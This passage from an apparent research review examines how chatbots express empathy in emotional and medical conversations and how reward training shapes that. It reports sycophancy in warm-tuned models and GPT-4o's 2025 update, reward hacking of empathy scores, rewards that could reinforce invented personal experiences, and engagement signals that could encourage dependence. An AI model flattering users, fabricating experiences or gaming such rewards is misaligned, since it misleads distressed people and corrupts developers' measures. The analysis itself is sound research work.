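Assistants sometimes also use the same wording. In *Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information*, a researcher told ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini about a prostate cancer diagnosis and worries about sex after treatment. All three called the concern "completely understandable" within their first two sentences.

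### How different the human replies really are

The gap between the 6% match rate for Reddit comments and the models' 60–83% partly reflects how the researchers set up the comparison. Self-disclosure appeared in 68% of the Reddit comments, and the template has no place for it. A comment that begins "My sister had the same scare" therefore fails to match, however conventional the rest is. In the first study, only 17% of human replies included self-disclosure, and 40% of all human replies matched. An assistant can't honestly copy this kind of variety because it has no such personal experiences to share.

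The instructions differed too. The models had to write as peer supporters in 100 to 150 words, while the freelance writers had to write as a close friend at any length. Each model is also a single writer, whereas the Reddit comments came from a large community. A fairer test of human diversity would be to check whether each of the 27 freelancers kept to a habit of their own.

These points weaken the contrast but don't remove it. Three model families share the template, so someone who switches assistants to get a different response may get much the same one. Training in psychology may have taught some of the human writers to paraphrase and validate first. Gueorguieva and colleagues also can't rule out that a few of the writers used AI.

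People evidently liked the models' replies, but the study doesn't show that they liked them because of the template. To find out, researchers could compare ratings of human replies that match the template with ratings of those that don't. Gueorguieva and colleagues say they set out to describe the common pattern, not to recommend it. They also warn that a reply that validates everyone in the same way can't fully reflect the situation, and suggest this may be one way sycophancy arises. For example, a model could tell users that their anger makes sense whether they had been wronged or were in the wrong themselves.

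### Cues that assistants miss

The models in that study were told to be empathic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlikely Storyteller*, compared a model's replies with and without such an instruction. They took 1,000 consultations from a Chinese medical website and had o3-mini answer the same patients twice, once with no special prompt and once with a short prompt asking for storytelling, empathy, personal detail and clarity. An AI annotator coded the replies, and an expert checked and corrected its labels.

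| | Physicians | o3-mini, no prompt | o3-mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive statements per reply | 0.09 | 0.43 | 1.99 |
| Replies that link an emotion to the patient's situation | 3% | 14% | 99% |

Without the prompt, 69% of o3-mini's replies contained no supportive statement, compared with 93% of the physicians' replies. When the model did offer support, it was often in a stock opening or closing line. Wang and colleagues contrast this with returning to the patient's worry when it bears on a decision.

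The 69% is not a miss rate, because some of these patients may have wanted only a fact. The model also worked from a summary of each patient's query, which may have left out phrases that showed worry. With the prompt, 99% of replies explained why the patient's feelings made sense, and some of those replies probably went to people who had expressed no feelings. The model had seldom acknowledged emotion before the prompt and almost always did so with it, but there was little sign that it could tell when it should.

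Conversations with several turns show more clearly where assistants miss emotional cues. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 12 dialogues in which people asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ what to do about an invented medical problem. The experts adapted a scale that medical schools use to assess applicants' behaviour with patients. They found the models polite, but mixed in their sensitivity to emotion and poor at organising a conversation, partly because the models seldom asked questions.

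When the models said they were "sorry to hear" something, it tended to be the first complaint. They did not use similar language later, when delivering more alarming information. In one conversation, the model first described months of abdominal pain as likely to pass, then called the vomiting a cause for concern. The user asked twice how urgent it was, and both answers began "I'm sorry", but the model was apologising for having found no information.

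In another, a user played a new mother who had nearly fainted, and mentioned that a friend had suggested she might have postnatal depression. The model listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar as possible causes, but did not discuss depression or ask how she was feeling.

In one of the better conversations, the model said it was sorry about the user's stomach ache, asked about food and stress, and suggested working out the cause together. Two turns later it returned an empty message, and the user had to ask whether to see a doctor.

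Twelve conversations are too few to estimate how often any of this happens, and Amelung and colleagues chose the longest ones, which may have gone on because the answers were poor. The users were also acting out a scenario, so they had less reason to show fear than real patients would. The transcripts are more useful for identifying failures to look for.

A constructive reply can also miss an emotional cue. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, a GPT model pointed out a patient's mistake, said it was not too late to correct it, and proposed sensible actions. Human raters cared more about whether a supporter recognised the patient's pain and frustration, which the reply failed to do. The researchers suspected that other language models might rate such replies highly. If so, an LLM judge could give a high score to a reply with a fault that people notice.

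All these results come from models that are at least a generation old by late 2026. Howcroft's pooled figures cover only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the newest model in Gueorguieva's comparison is Qwen3. It is unknown whether current assistants still follow the template, and the trend across models is unclear. Match rates fell from 90% to 60% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 but barely changed between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. The two studies also used different posts and labelling methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels were only moderately accurate when the researchers checked them against the human labels, so labelling errors may explain some of the fall in match rates.

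### Sympathy followed by advice

An assistant that says "That sounds frightening" and then lists six things to try resembles a doctor who buries an empathic statement in medical talk. Many of the replies that match the template follow this pattern. When someone told GPT-4 Turbo that their rage at a video game had led to self-harm, it expressed sorrow, called the passion understandable and gave a numbered list of strategies without asking about the self-harm.

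In the meetings October studied, families seldom shared hopes or fears after a buried statement. Users may not react the same way. A family that doesn't respond before the doctor speaks again may lose the chance, but a user can scroll back to the first line, take time to think and answer only that line. The template also often returns to validation after the advice, which gives the user a second chance to respond to it.

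Still, there is reason to expect some similarity to buried empathy, because a reply that ends with a list of tasks suggests that the conversation has moved on to tasks. A user who wanted to talk about the fear then has to change the subject back. This similarity is a hypothesis that has yet to be tested. Researchers could test it by giving users the same sympathetic sentence either alone or followed by advice, then counting how many say more about the feeling.

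### Where assistants and clinicians differ

The most obvious difference between doctors and assistants is time pressure. A doctor may pass over a worry because other patients are waiting, but an assistant doesn't face this pressure, so its omissions need another explanation. The increase from 14% to 99% in Wang's experiment suggests that the assistant's instructions are a large part of that explanation. A developer can change those in an afternoon, whereas Tulsky's oncologists needed an hour of individual feedback for a smaller improvement. It is harder to get the assistant to acknowledge emotion only where it would help.

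A text-based assistant can show attention only through what it says, because it can't nod or wait quietly while someone talks. Specific references to the user's message therefore matter more than they would in a clinic.

A long reply from a doctor is evidence of effort because it takes time the doctor could have spent on something else. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that readers may take a longer message as a sign of concern. An assistant can produce four paragraphs as easily as one, so the length of its reply isn't evidence of concern, and a frightened reader may have to search a long reply for the answer.

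A doctor can ring with the result or ask the patient to come back if the pain gets worse, but Amelung and colleagues point out that an assistant usually has to send the user to someone else. In a clinic, this might look like a way of getting rid of the patient, but it can be the most caring response available to an assistant. Users in Amelung's transcripts also typed single words and changed the subject without explanation, which would seem rude to a doctor. Coding systems built on spoken visits may therefore miss worries that users express in a few words.

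### "I'm sorry" from an assistant

Clinicians can feel the empathy they express, even if they sometimes don't, but no one has established that an assistant feels anything when it does the same. Training assistants to express empathy therefore raises a question of honesty that training clinicians in bedside manner doesn't raise in the same form.

None of the 303 model replies in Gueorguieva's first study claimed a similar experience, which would have been the clearest falsehood. The researchers mention that users might find such a claim deceptive. "I'm sorry to hear that" is harder to classify. It can be a report of sadness, which an assistant has no clear basis for making, or a convention, like the apology on a notice about a broken lift, which hardly anyone reads as a report of the lift company's feelings. Stronger language is more likely to mislead. "My heart breaks for you" is hard to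 read as a convention, especially for a lonely person who talks to the assistant every night.

Users disagree about how much of this they want. Amelung and colleagues cite earlier research in which some people found it offensive for a machine to pretend to have emotions. Thornton objects more generally, comparing empathic AI to a placebo and arguing that even clear benefits may not justify using it. The comparison is imperfect, because a patient who takes a placebo may not know what it is, while most users know they are talking to AI. However, knowing this doesn't tell them whether the AI feels the sympathy it expresses.

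Developers can avoid much of the difficulty because most of the useful tactics make no claim about the user's feelings. For example, an assistant can ask about the user's sister instead of guessing that "waiting must be harder after what happened to your sister." Amelung and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers work on gathering and giving the right information sensitively instead of training models to produce superficial apologies and condolences. An occasional "I'm sorry" after a death would still be ordinary courtesy, and leaving it out might seem cold.

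## Training experiments: what reward signals teach

Assistants from different companies tend to follow much the same order when they comfort people, possibly because of how developers train them. Several research groups have now trained models with rewards for empathy, which provides some evidence of what they learn from such rewards.

### How a reward could produce a template

Most of these groups used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same message, a judge scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It then makes above-average replies more likely and below-average ones less likely. The strength of the push depends on the reply's advantage:

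$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r_j is the reply's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The example below skips the division by σ, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

Suppose the woman waiting for her biopsy result got Reply A, which apologised, validated her feelings and advised her to ring the clinic. She writes back, "I keep thinking about what the surgeon told her." The model drafts four replies, and a judge scores each for empathy from 1 to 10. The scores are invented.

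| Draft | Score | Advantage | Tactics repeated from Reply A | Score after penalty | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. It sounds like this is weighing on you, which is completely understandable. Try to rest tonight." | 8 | +2 | 4 | 4 | −0.75 |
| "What did the surgeon tell her?" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | +1.25 |
| "It's as if the surgeon had been talking about you. Which part keeps coming back?" | 7 | +1 | 1 | 6 | +1.25 |
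| "My own sister went through this, and she was fine." | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | −1.75 |

The mean score is 6, so training pushes the model hardest towards the stock reply, even though that reply mostly repeats what the woman has just been told. The penalty subtracts one point for each tactic that Reply A also used. This lowers the mean to 4.75, and the stock reply now scores below the mean while both replies that ask about the surgeon score above it.

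The stock reply also does well over many conversations because it is hard to get wrong. Suppose it always scores 8, while a specific guess about what someone fears scores 9 if it is right and 4 if it is wrong. If 60% of guesses are right, they average 7. A model that can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones will score higher by never guessing, even though a guess would be the better reply for most users. The judge also scores each conversation separately, so it doesn't penalize a sentence for having been sent to thousands of other people.

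Nobody has shown that this is where the template came from. The example replies that developers use for fine-tuning may already follow the template, as did 40% of the replies by writers with psychology degrees. Researchers could find out by checking the same model's replies for the template before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding variety

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied repetition within a conversation in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*. They trained a model to label each sentence with the ten tactics from the single-reply study, then measured "stickiness", the probability that a tactic in one reply reappears in the next. In 322 emotional-support conversations with real users, stickiness was between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, compared with 0.27 for human supporters in 50 other conversations.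 BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, was almost the same for people and models, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the difference.

Part of the gap exists because the models put more tactics into each reply. Someone who picks two of the ten tactics at random for every reply will repeat 20% of them on average, and someone who picks five will repeat 50%. But the models were also much more likely to use a tactic if they had just used it, which was hardly true of the people.

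Zhan and colleagues' training method, MINT, rewards both empathy and novelty. The empathy score comes from PsychoCounsel, a reward model trained on more than 36,000 preferences between replies in counselling dialogues. The novelty score is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another:

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{10} p_t(k)\,\log\frac{p_t(k)}{p_{t-1}(k)}$$

Here p_t(k) is the share of tactic k among the labels in the current reply, and p_{t−1}(k) is its share in the previous one. D is zero if the mix of tactics hasn't changed, and it grows as the reply makes more use of tactics that were rare or absent in the previous one. Zhan and colleagues rescale the two scores to run from 0 to 1 within each group of eight replies, then add them. They also reduce the reward for replies longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

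Two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, were trained and then tested on 315 turns from the conversations with human supporters. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, scored empathy.

| Who wrote the replies | Empathy (1–5) | Words | Tactics per reply | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 2.90 | 21 | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| **1.7B model** | | | | |
| Untrained, asked to be empathic | 3.60 | 70 | 4.5 | 0.51 |
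| Trained for empathy only | 4.42 | 199 | 6.4 | 0.65 |
| Trained for empathy and novelty | 4.54 | 171 | 5.0 | 0.51 |
| **4B model** | | | | |
| Untrained, asked to be empathic | 3.75 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.57 |
| Trained for empathy only | 4.62 | 205 | 6.6 | 0.67 |
| Trained for empathy and novelty | 4.67 | 170 | 4.7 | 0.42 |

Compared with the untrained models, MINT raised empathy by an average of 25.3%. The empathy reward alone raised it by about 23%, so the novelty reward added little. Its main effect was to reduce repetition, which fell by 26.3% on the 4B model. That model used as many tactics per reply as it did before training, so repetition fell because the model varied them more. On the 1.7B model, the novelty reward cancelled the increase in repetition that the empathy reward had caused, but did not reduce repetition below the untrained level.

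That increase is the closest thing to direct evidence that rewarding perceived empathy makes replies more repetitive, but much of it comes from replies growing from about 70 words to 200, which left room for more tactics. The empathy reward, which was built on counselling principles, also apparently taught the models the useful habit of asking questions, which most assistants seldom do when someone is upset. On a five-point scale for encouraging the user to say more, the untrained models scored about 1.6, and the models trained for empathy alone scored 4.6 and 4.9.

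The evaluation was only partly independent of the reward. The empathy judge was a different model from the one that supplied the reward, and it agreed with experts about as well as they agreed with each other, though poorly on dismissive replies (kappa 0.35). But the same labelling model awarded points for novelty and measured stickiness, so a reply it mislabelled as varied would have scored well on both. The trained models also wrote each test reply as the next turn in a human supporter's conversation, never in one of their own, so Zhan and colleagues say they can't tell whether the variety would last in a real exchange.

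It is also unclear how much users mind repetition. Users rated their experience in 69 of the conversations, and those who encountered more repetition were less willing to use the assistant again (correlation −0.29, p = 0.017). This is weak evidence, because only this one of eight such correlations was statistically significant.

### What novelty could wrongly encourage

Good supporters sometimes need to do the same thing repeatedly. Zhan and colleagues print a conversation in which a human supporter asks at least one question in each of five consecutive replies. The other person, who is exhausted after a promotion, talks first about feeling detached, then about fearing they will let people down, and then about guilt over their family and a spouse who only wants to discuss logistics. A novelty reward would have favoured doing something else after the first question.

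Another version of the reward, which favored using many tactics within one reply rather than novelty between replies, caused a worse problem. The models learned to use almost nine of the ten tactics, and their score for shifting attention to themselves rose from about 1.1 to 3.6 for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. The scoring guide's examples of this fault include "I have been in that position as well". Self-disclosure is one of the ten tactics, so rewarding a model for using them all encourages it to invent personal experiences.

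The novelty reward could have the same effect if raters were more lenient. In the worked example, the story about the model's own sister received no penalty because it was new. If the judge had scored it 6 instead of 3, adding the penalty would have raised its advantage from −0.75 to +0.50, so training would have reinforced a lie.

A model could also satisfy the reward by giving every user validation in the first reply, a question in the second and a reappraisal in the third. Each conversation would look varied even though they all followed the same sequence.

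### Fixed rubrics

An assistant trained on a single learned score for empathy can find ways to raise the score without replying better. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports severe reward hacking of this kind with one such reward model. Yes-or-no scores and comparison with a reference answer were more robust. Other groups have responded by specifying what they want in a rubric.

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Kardia-R1*, built their training data from 671 profiles on a personality forum. GPT-4o played both the user and the supporter in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers fine-tuned small models on the easier conversations, then used GRPO on the harder ones with three rewards of equal weight:

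- The output has the required four parts, namely an account of the user, some reasoning, an emotion label and a reply.
- The emotion label matches the one in the data.
- A language model, Qwen3-8B, gives the reply a high score for relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with the profile, and safety.

If the five qualities count equally, empathy makes up a fifteenth of the reward. The emotion label counts for five times as much, although a model can correctly label someone "afraid" and still write nothing useful about the fear.

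GPT-5-mini then graded the results on the same five qualities. For the model built on Qwen2.5-7B, empathy rose from 2.59 to 3.74 out of 5 after fine-tuning and to 3.79 after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from imitating GPT-4o's examples rather than from the rubric. The rubric improved consistency with the profile more, from 4.39 to 4.64. A general-purpose reward model reduced empathy to 3.10.

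Three psychology experts also compared replies to 160 test cases and generally preferred Kardia-R1's to those from GPT-4o and PsyLLM, a model for mental health counselling. The change of judge made this evaluation somewhat independent of the reward, but the experts still used the same five qualities. They didn't compare Kardia-R1 with the version that had only been fine-tuned, so their preferences can't show that the rubric reward helped.

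A different research group later tested Kardia-R1 on three benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues had not used. Kardia-R1 beat its base model on one and did worse on the other two, and this pattern held with each of the three judges used for scoring. The unfamiliar format may have put Kardia-R1 at a disadvantage, and the testers were promoting a rival method. Still, the result suggests that a model's score can depend heavily on which rubric is used.

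### Priorities that change by turn

That rival method comes from Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a fixed rubric is wrong for a conversation in which someone first needs reassurance, then understanding, then help with what to do. Their system, CARE, writes a new rubric at every turn. It divides the weight between cognitive empathy (understanding the user's situation), affective empathy (validating the emotion) and proactive empathy (helping the user to act), and writes specific criteria for each. The reward is

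$$r = \sum_d w_d\,\bar{s}_d$$

where w_d is the weight of each kind of empathy at that turn and s̄_d is the reply's average score on its criteria.

The idea fits the clinical evidence well. A patient who wants a different skin cream needs a prescription, while a frightened patient may need the doctor to stop talking. The idea also helps with October's buried statements, since a rubric could reward a pause at one turn and advice at another.

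Huang and colleagues trained the rubric writer on about 1,500 example rubrics and 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared. On 166 new pairs, its rubrics scored the annotators' choice higher 59% of the time, scored the other reply higher 29% of the time, and tied in the rest. A reward that reverses people's preferences this often is usable, but it could teach a model a good deal of behaviour that people like less. The rubrics also changed more slowly over a conversation than the idea behind them suggests. On average, they gave affective empathy the most weight until about the eighth turn, and training conversations lasted only eight turns.

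The researchers added CARE to *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) and *MICA* (2026), two methods that train a model in conversation with simulated users. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored replies during training, and three other models judged the evaluation on three benchmarks. CARE came first on all three benchmarks, but its scores varied greatly with the judge. On one benchmark, the version built on RLVER was rated fully successful in 88% of conversations when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge and 30% when GPT-5.5 was.

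Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology compared replies from CARE, RLVER and MICA without knowing which was which, and chose CARE's 52% of the time. This check is more independent than Kardia-R1's, but not fully independent, because one judge came from the same model family as the training scorer and one benchmark, EMPA, uses the same three kinds of empathy as the reward. The annotators also judged the replies as onlookers, and no one tested CARE on people who were in trouble.

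Huang and colleagues found no general decline in coding, mathematics or following instructions. Those tests don't measure whether a kinder model had become more likely to agree with a user who was wrong.

### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning, then fine-tuned five models on the results. They tested these models with questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

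| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The range of 10 to 30 points in the article's summary presumably describes the worse conditions, since the averages for plain questions on the four tests ran from 4.9 to 8.6. In the article's illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees. This matters for emotional disclosures because the accuracy gap was widest when the user was sad. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except in the smallest model, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the gap.

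As a check, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth rather than fine-tuning itself caused the errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They repeated the experiment with nearly ten times as many conversations and also trained models on the original, unaltered replies. This often did as much damage as training on the warm replies. On a test of common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 65% in both cases. They conclude that the root cause was the unfamiliar training data, not warmth.

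Both groups may be right about the models they tested. Two of Shi's three models had only 8 billion parameters, while Ibrahim's cold versions used much larger models, and small models tend to lose more in any fine-tuning. But Shi's second experiment suggests that warmth is also partly to blame. The researchers used a smaller dataset that resembled the tests to train one version of each model to be warm everywhere and another to adapt, answering mistaken opinions firmly and people who wanted support warmly. On a test of whether a model sticks to what it believes under pressure, the always-warm version of all three models did worse than both the adaptive version and the original model. The adaptive answers may have differed in content as well as tone, so warmth may not fully explain the result.

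Ibrahim's experiment and these two used example replies for training rather than a reward. Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward centred on empathy, which improved empathy but weakened factual recall and honesty about beliefs.

Developers who try to reduce sycophancy can make models too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where users were either wrong or deserved some validation. The models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but made seven of them more likely to withhold warranted validation. With a milder instruction that explicitly allowed warmth, two of the four models tested still had this problem.

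### Immediate ratings as a reward

A user's rating is valuable as a reward mainly because it comes from the person who made the disclosure. Experts and language models are poor at guessing how a reply felt to its recipient. In the study of women with incurable breast cancer, higher empathy ratings from patients were associated with lower anxiety after the visit, but higher ratings from oncologists were not.

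But a reply can please someone by agreeing with them, and GPT-4o's sycophantic update in April 2025 is the clearest case. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account added that the usual checks relied on much the same signal as the training. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company launched the update because users had responded well. If a reward favours agreeable replies, a trial that counts thumbs-up will favour them too.

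Ratings also have less obvious faults. Patients are reluctant to criticise a doctor, so most scores are high and barely distinguish a good reply from an adequate one. A person who rates only one reply can't penalise a phrase for being repeated across many replies. Raters can also miss that a reply endorses a one-sided story, as many of the untrained raters in Chi's study did.

### Counting phrases

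A reward for a particular phrase or tactic is easy to implement and inspect, and two coders will usually agree on whether a response contains it. It would also address the frequent failure of clinicians and assistants to say anything about a worry. Scripted compassion calmed women who watched it on video, so a standard phrase can help.

A model can easily game a reward for a phrase such as "I'm sorry to hear that" by saying it every time, as a student can with an OSCE checklist. It still gets the reward if it buries the phrase under six items of advice. If developers penalise the phrase instead, the model can switch to "that sounds incredibly tough", which is just as general. A phrase count makes more sense for monitoring than as a training target, because developers could see from a sudden rise in one opening line that some other reward had gone wrong.

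### The user's next message

October and colleagues got their best evidence from what families said next, and training could use a user's next message in the same way. That message can show that the user took up an invitation to talk or corrected a wrong guess, and it requires no extra effort from the user.

GRPO compares several replies to the same message, but a real user can answer only one of them, so researchers rely on simulated users. In RLVER, a language model with a persona and a hidden intention updates an emotion score after every reply, and the final score becomes the reward. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) scores the simulated user's next emotion as positive, neutral or negative, then compares it with the emotions that alternative replies would have produced. MICA rewards the change in the user's state from one turn to the next, because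 otherwise a poor reply to an already calm user would score well.

Models trained this way can overfit to the simulated user. RLVER raised a small model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 on a benchmark that simulated users with the same language model used in training. When Huang and colleagues retested the trained model with other judges, it scored between 47 and 65, still well above the original model. On EQBench3, which uses role-play and the analysis of transcripts, it scored within two points of the original under every judge. Wang and colleagues also found that models tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you" unless they had to write out their reasoning first.

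With real users, the risks depend on what the reward measures. If it measures further disclosure, an assistant can get a higher reward by keeping someone in distress. The woman with the biopsy might have said all she wanted to about her sister, but another question about the surgeon would still bring another painful answer. If the reward measures positive emotion, an assistant can raise it with false reassurance. "It's almost certainly nothing" might get thanks on Tuesday and make Thursday's call much worse. The two rewards would also treat tears differently, since October's coders counted them as a sign of alliance and a score for positive emotion would count them as failure.

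A user's silence is hard to score under either version because people stop replying for different reasons. One user may close the app satisfied after learning that the clinic phones by mid-afternoon, while another may leave because the reply was useless.

### Later outcomes

Developers want to know whether a conversation did any good, such as whether the woman rang the clinic, slept, or told someone she was frightened. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Flattery is less likely to improve an outcome measured a week later than to earn a thumbs-up, and measuring such outcomes could expose harm that ratings miss. In Curtis's trial, for example, patients' ratings of communication hardly changed, while their depressive symptoms rose.

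The clinical trials suggest that such a signal would be weak. Talking in Primary Care, which included 806 patients in pain, found no effect on pain over six months. A trial needs about 1,570 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% power. A company with millions of users could run that trial to compare two finished models. But it could not use the trial to tell which of eight replies to one message was best, because the woman's biopsy result would affect her week far more than any sentence from an assistant.

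A model can also game a later outcome, particularly if the developer chooses one that is easy to record, such as return visits. An assistant can increase return visits by encouraging reliance, for example by suggesting that it understands the user better than her family does. Long-term satisfaction has a similar weakness, because people can be satisfied with something they depend on. Even Zhan's evidence against repetition relies on users' willingness to come back, which could reflect good support or the start of a habit.

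Rewarding lower distress would remove some of that incentive, but it could also teach an assistant to avoid honest conversations about dying. Curtis thought such conversations might have made some of his patients sad.

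## Rubrics and evaluations for replies to emotional messages

Most of the models in those training experiments learned from conversations in which someone was plainly upset, so no one had to decide whether a message called for empathy. An assistant in everyday use also gets questions about dosages, homework and train times. An evaluation that rewards sympathy in every reply will favour an assistant that offers it even when answering those questions.

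### Whether a message calls for empathy

The Empathy Applicability Framework (Randhawa and colleagues, January 2026) lists cues for when a patient's query calls for each kind of response. A query calls for an emotional reaction if the patient expresses or implies distress, describes a serious illness such as cancer, or is worried about a close relative. It calls for an interpretation, a statement that shows understanding, if it involves feelings, distressing uncertainty, or symptoms or circumstances that affect the patient emotionally. The framework leaves out questions that explore a patient's feelings, because Randhawa and colleagues were studying single messages and thought a clinician must first decide whether to acknowledge anything.

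Randhawa and colleagues drew up the cues from 300 queries in two collections of online medical consultations. Two annotators in Pakistan, neither with medical training, practised on 200 queries and then labelled 1,296 more independently. GPT-4o labelled the same queries, and another 8,000 on its own. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict the labels.

| | Emotional reaction | Interpretation |
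|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two annotators (kappa) | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Agreement of GPT-4o with the annotators, where they agreed with each other (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy of RoBERTa trained on the annotators' labels | 92% | 87% |
| Accuracy of RoBERTa trained on GPT-4o's labels | 85% | 78% |
| Accuracy of answering "yes" every time | 52% | 53% |

The classifier is good at clear cases, but its accuracy figures overstate how well it would handle the full range of queries an assistant receives, because the test included only queries on which the annotators agreed. They disagreed about the need for an emotional reaction in 24% of queries and about the need for an interpretation in 31%.

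Implied distress caused much of the disagreement. In one query about pain and the menstrual cycle, the female annotator saw distressing uncertainty, while the male annotator saw a request for a diagnosis. When Randhawa reviewed 50 queries with possible implied distress, more than half could reasonably be read either way. The framework's own examples are also hard to tell apart. Under the framework, someone who asks whether to be concerned about an ankle that swells after a long walk needs no empathy, but "I am wondering if I should see a doctor" counts as distress.

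GPT-4o also had trouble judging medical seriousness. It called for an emotional reaction to 100 queries about symptoms where the annotators did not. In a sample of 25 of these, it had correctly spotted a serious condition in 10, such as complications after a liver transplant, and overreacted to something vivid but minor in 11, such as a numb lip after dental trouble. The other four were borderline. The model also tended to treat physical discomfort as emotional distress. Randhawa and colleagues suspect a Western bias in its training data, but with only two annotators they can't separate a cultural difference from a personal one.

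Annotators without medical training were chosen to capture the patient's perspective. But they were still onlookers, and none of the patients said what they had wanted. A fair evaluation would accept either a brief acknowledgement or a plain answer to disputed messages.

### Marking three replies

Suppose a woman writes to an assistant, "I've just been diagnosed with breast cancer. The kids don't know yet. What does stage II mean?" Under the framework, the cancer calls for an emotional reaction, and the secret she is keeping at home calls for an interpretation. She has also asked a factual question. Here are three possible replies:

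- **Reply C:** "I'm sorry to hear that. In breast cancer, stage II usually means that the cancer is in the breast and perhaps a few nearby lymph nodes, but hasn't spread to other parts of the body."
- **Reply D:** "I'm so sorry you're going through this. A cancer diagnosis is overwhelming, and everything you're feeling is valid. Stage II usually means that the cancer may have reached nearby lymph nodes but not other parts of the body. Write down your questions for your oncologist. You are going to get through this. Take things one day at a time. It's normal to feel scared. Lean on your friends and family."
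- **Reply E:** "In breast cancer, stage II usually means that the cancer is in the breast and perhaps a few nearby lymph nodes, but hasn't spread to other parts of the body. That's a lot to know while the kids don't. We can talk about telling them, or stay with the medical side, whichever you'd like."

Reply D matches all of Gueorguieva's template. The table shows how all three replies do on a checklist of phrases, then on a rubric based on the clinical research.

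| | Reply C | Reply D | Reply E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phrase checklist** | | | |
| Says sorry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Calls the user's feelings valid or normal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Offers encouragement | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total out of 3** | **1** | **3** | **0** |
| **Clinical rubric** | | | |
| Notices an emotional cue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fits this case | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers the question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves room to reply | 0 | 0 | 1 |
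| Gives no false reassurance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claims no personal experience | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total out of 6** | **4** | **3** | **6** |

Reply D ranks first on the checklist and Reply E last, and the rubric reverses them. All three replies acknowledge that the diagnosis is bad news, but only Reply E has a sympathetic sentence that wouldn't fit most other bad news. It also ends by letting the woman choose whether to talk about her children, which a VR-CoDES coder would record as leaving room for her to say more. Reply D promises her that she will get through it, which no one can know, and ends with tasks.

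The last two criteria differ from the codes used to credit clinicians' replies. The ECCS puts a shared feeling or experience at its highest level, but an assistant would have to invent one. The version that Shetty and colleagues adapted for text counts reassurance as confirmation without requiring that it be true, so Reply D could earn a high grade for "You are going to get through this."

This rubric is an illustration, and its example replies are invented to make the contrast clear. Nobody has tested whether two markers would agree on scores or whether users feel better understood by replies that score well. Markers would probably disagree most about "Fits this case", since even communication experts agreed only moderately on whether a reply showed understanding.

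Weighting the criteria equally is also a problem. A bare definition of stage II would score 3, the same as Reply D, because it answers the question and avoids false reassurance and invented experience. It might work better to fail any reply that contains either fault, so that a model can't make up for either one with a well-chosen question. A model could also learn to pass the rubric by repeating one detail from each message and ending with an offer to say more. Each reply would look attentive, but regular users would soon recognise the pattern.

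### A user who wants only facts

Another woman writes, "I've had enough sympathy for one day. It's breast cancer, stage II. Just tell me what that means." The Empathy Applicability Framework would still call for an emotional reaction, because it lists cancer as a cue for one and has no cue for someone who declines sympathy. The assistant should follow her request rather than the list.

The criteria about noticing a cue, fitting the case and leaving room to reply then don't apply, so the total is out of three. A plain, accurate definition that doesn't mention emotion gets full marks, but it scores zero on the phrase checklist. Reply C would also score three, although its apology doesn't fit what she asked for, so the rubric needs another criterion for following a stated preference.

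Many people won't say what kind of reply they want. "What does stage II breast cancer mean?" might come from a patient or from a student preparing for an exam. A direct answer serves both, and the patient can still say more afterward. Deducting points for missing empathy here would train the assistant to treat the student as a patient.

### What public benchmarks measure

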